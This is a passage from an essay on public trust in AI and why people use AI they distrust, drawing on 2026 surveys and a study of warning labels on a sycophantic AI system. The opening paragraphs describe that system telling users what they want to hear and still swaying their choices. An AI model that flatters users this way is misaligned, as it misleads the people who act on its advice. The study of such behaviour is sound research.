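*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an attempt to lower trust in a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some of the 2,610 participants who used it saw a warning about this tendency. The warnings lowered moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

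The change in trust was too small for this result to show that trust doesn't affect behaviour. Even if trust affected behaviour as strongly as the Melbourne correlation of 0.48 would allow, a fall of 0.18 in trust would reduce the system's influence by only about 0.09 standard deviations, less than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth considering. The experiment does suggest that a warning label gives people little protection, whatever it does to their trust.

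### Using what one doesn't trust

More than a billion people now use AI. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google, and in 20 of them over half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found an almost even split in early October, with 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. More people used AI weekly than viewed it favourably. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

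The White Paper's premise therefore looks wrong as a general account of what holds back AI, at least for the chatbots and similar tools that most people now use, but it could still be right about particular uses. A patient who depends on an AI rating of her scan takes a much bigger risk than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and can ignore a bad answer. Widespread use of chatbots is thus only weak evidence that patients will accept AI ratings of their scans.

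The gap may exist partly because people rely on AI without trusting it, as Baier's customer can rely on a shopkeeper's fear of losing business. A person who checks everything a chatbot writes needs little trust in it. But such checking can't explain all use, because two in three employees in the Melbourne study reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. Some of them were probably in a hurry. People who say in surveys that they are wary of AI may still use it at work without much caution.

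Others have little choice. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Some people don't know they are using it. In the same study, 90% of respondents used social media, but nearly half didn't know that it relies on AI. A patient whose hospital runs every scan through AI software counts as a user even if nobody asked her, so the hospital's usage figures would not show a fall in trust.

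People may also trust a product but not the industry that makes it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes distrust of big technology companies among supporters of both American parties. In Navigator Research's October poll, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less. Even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans overwhelmingly favoured more. These views are compatible, since a person can find a chatbot useful every day but still expect the company that makes it to cut corners and want that company inspected.
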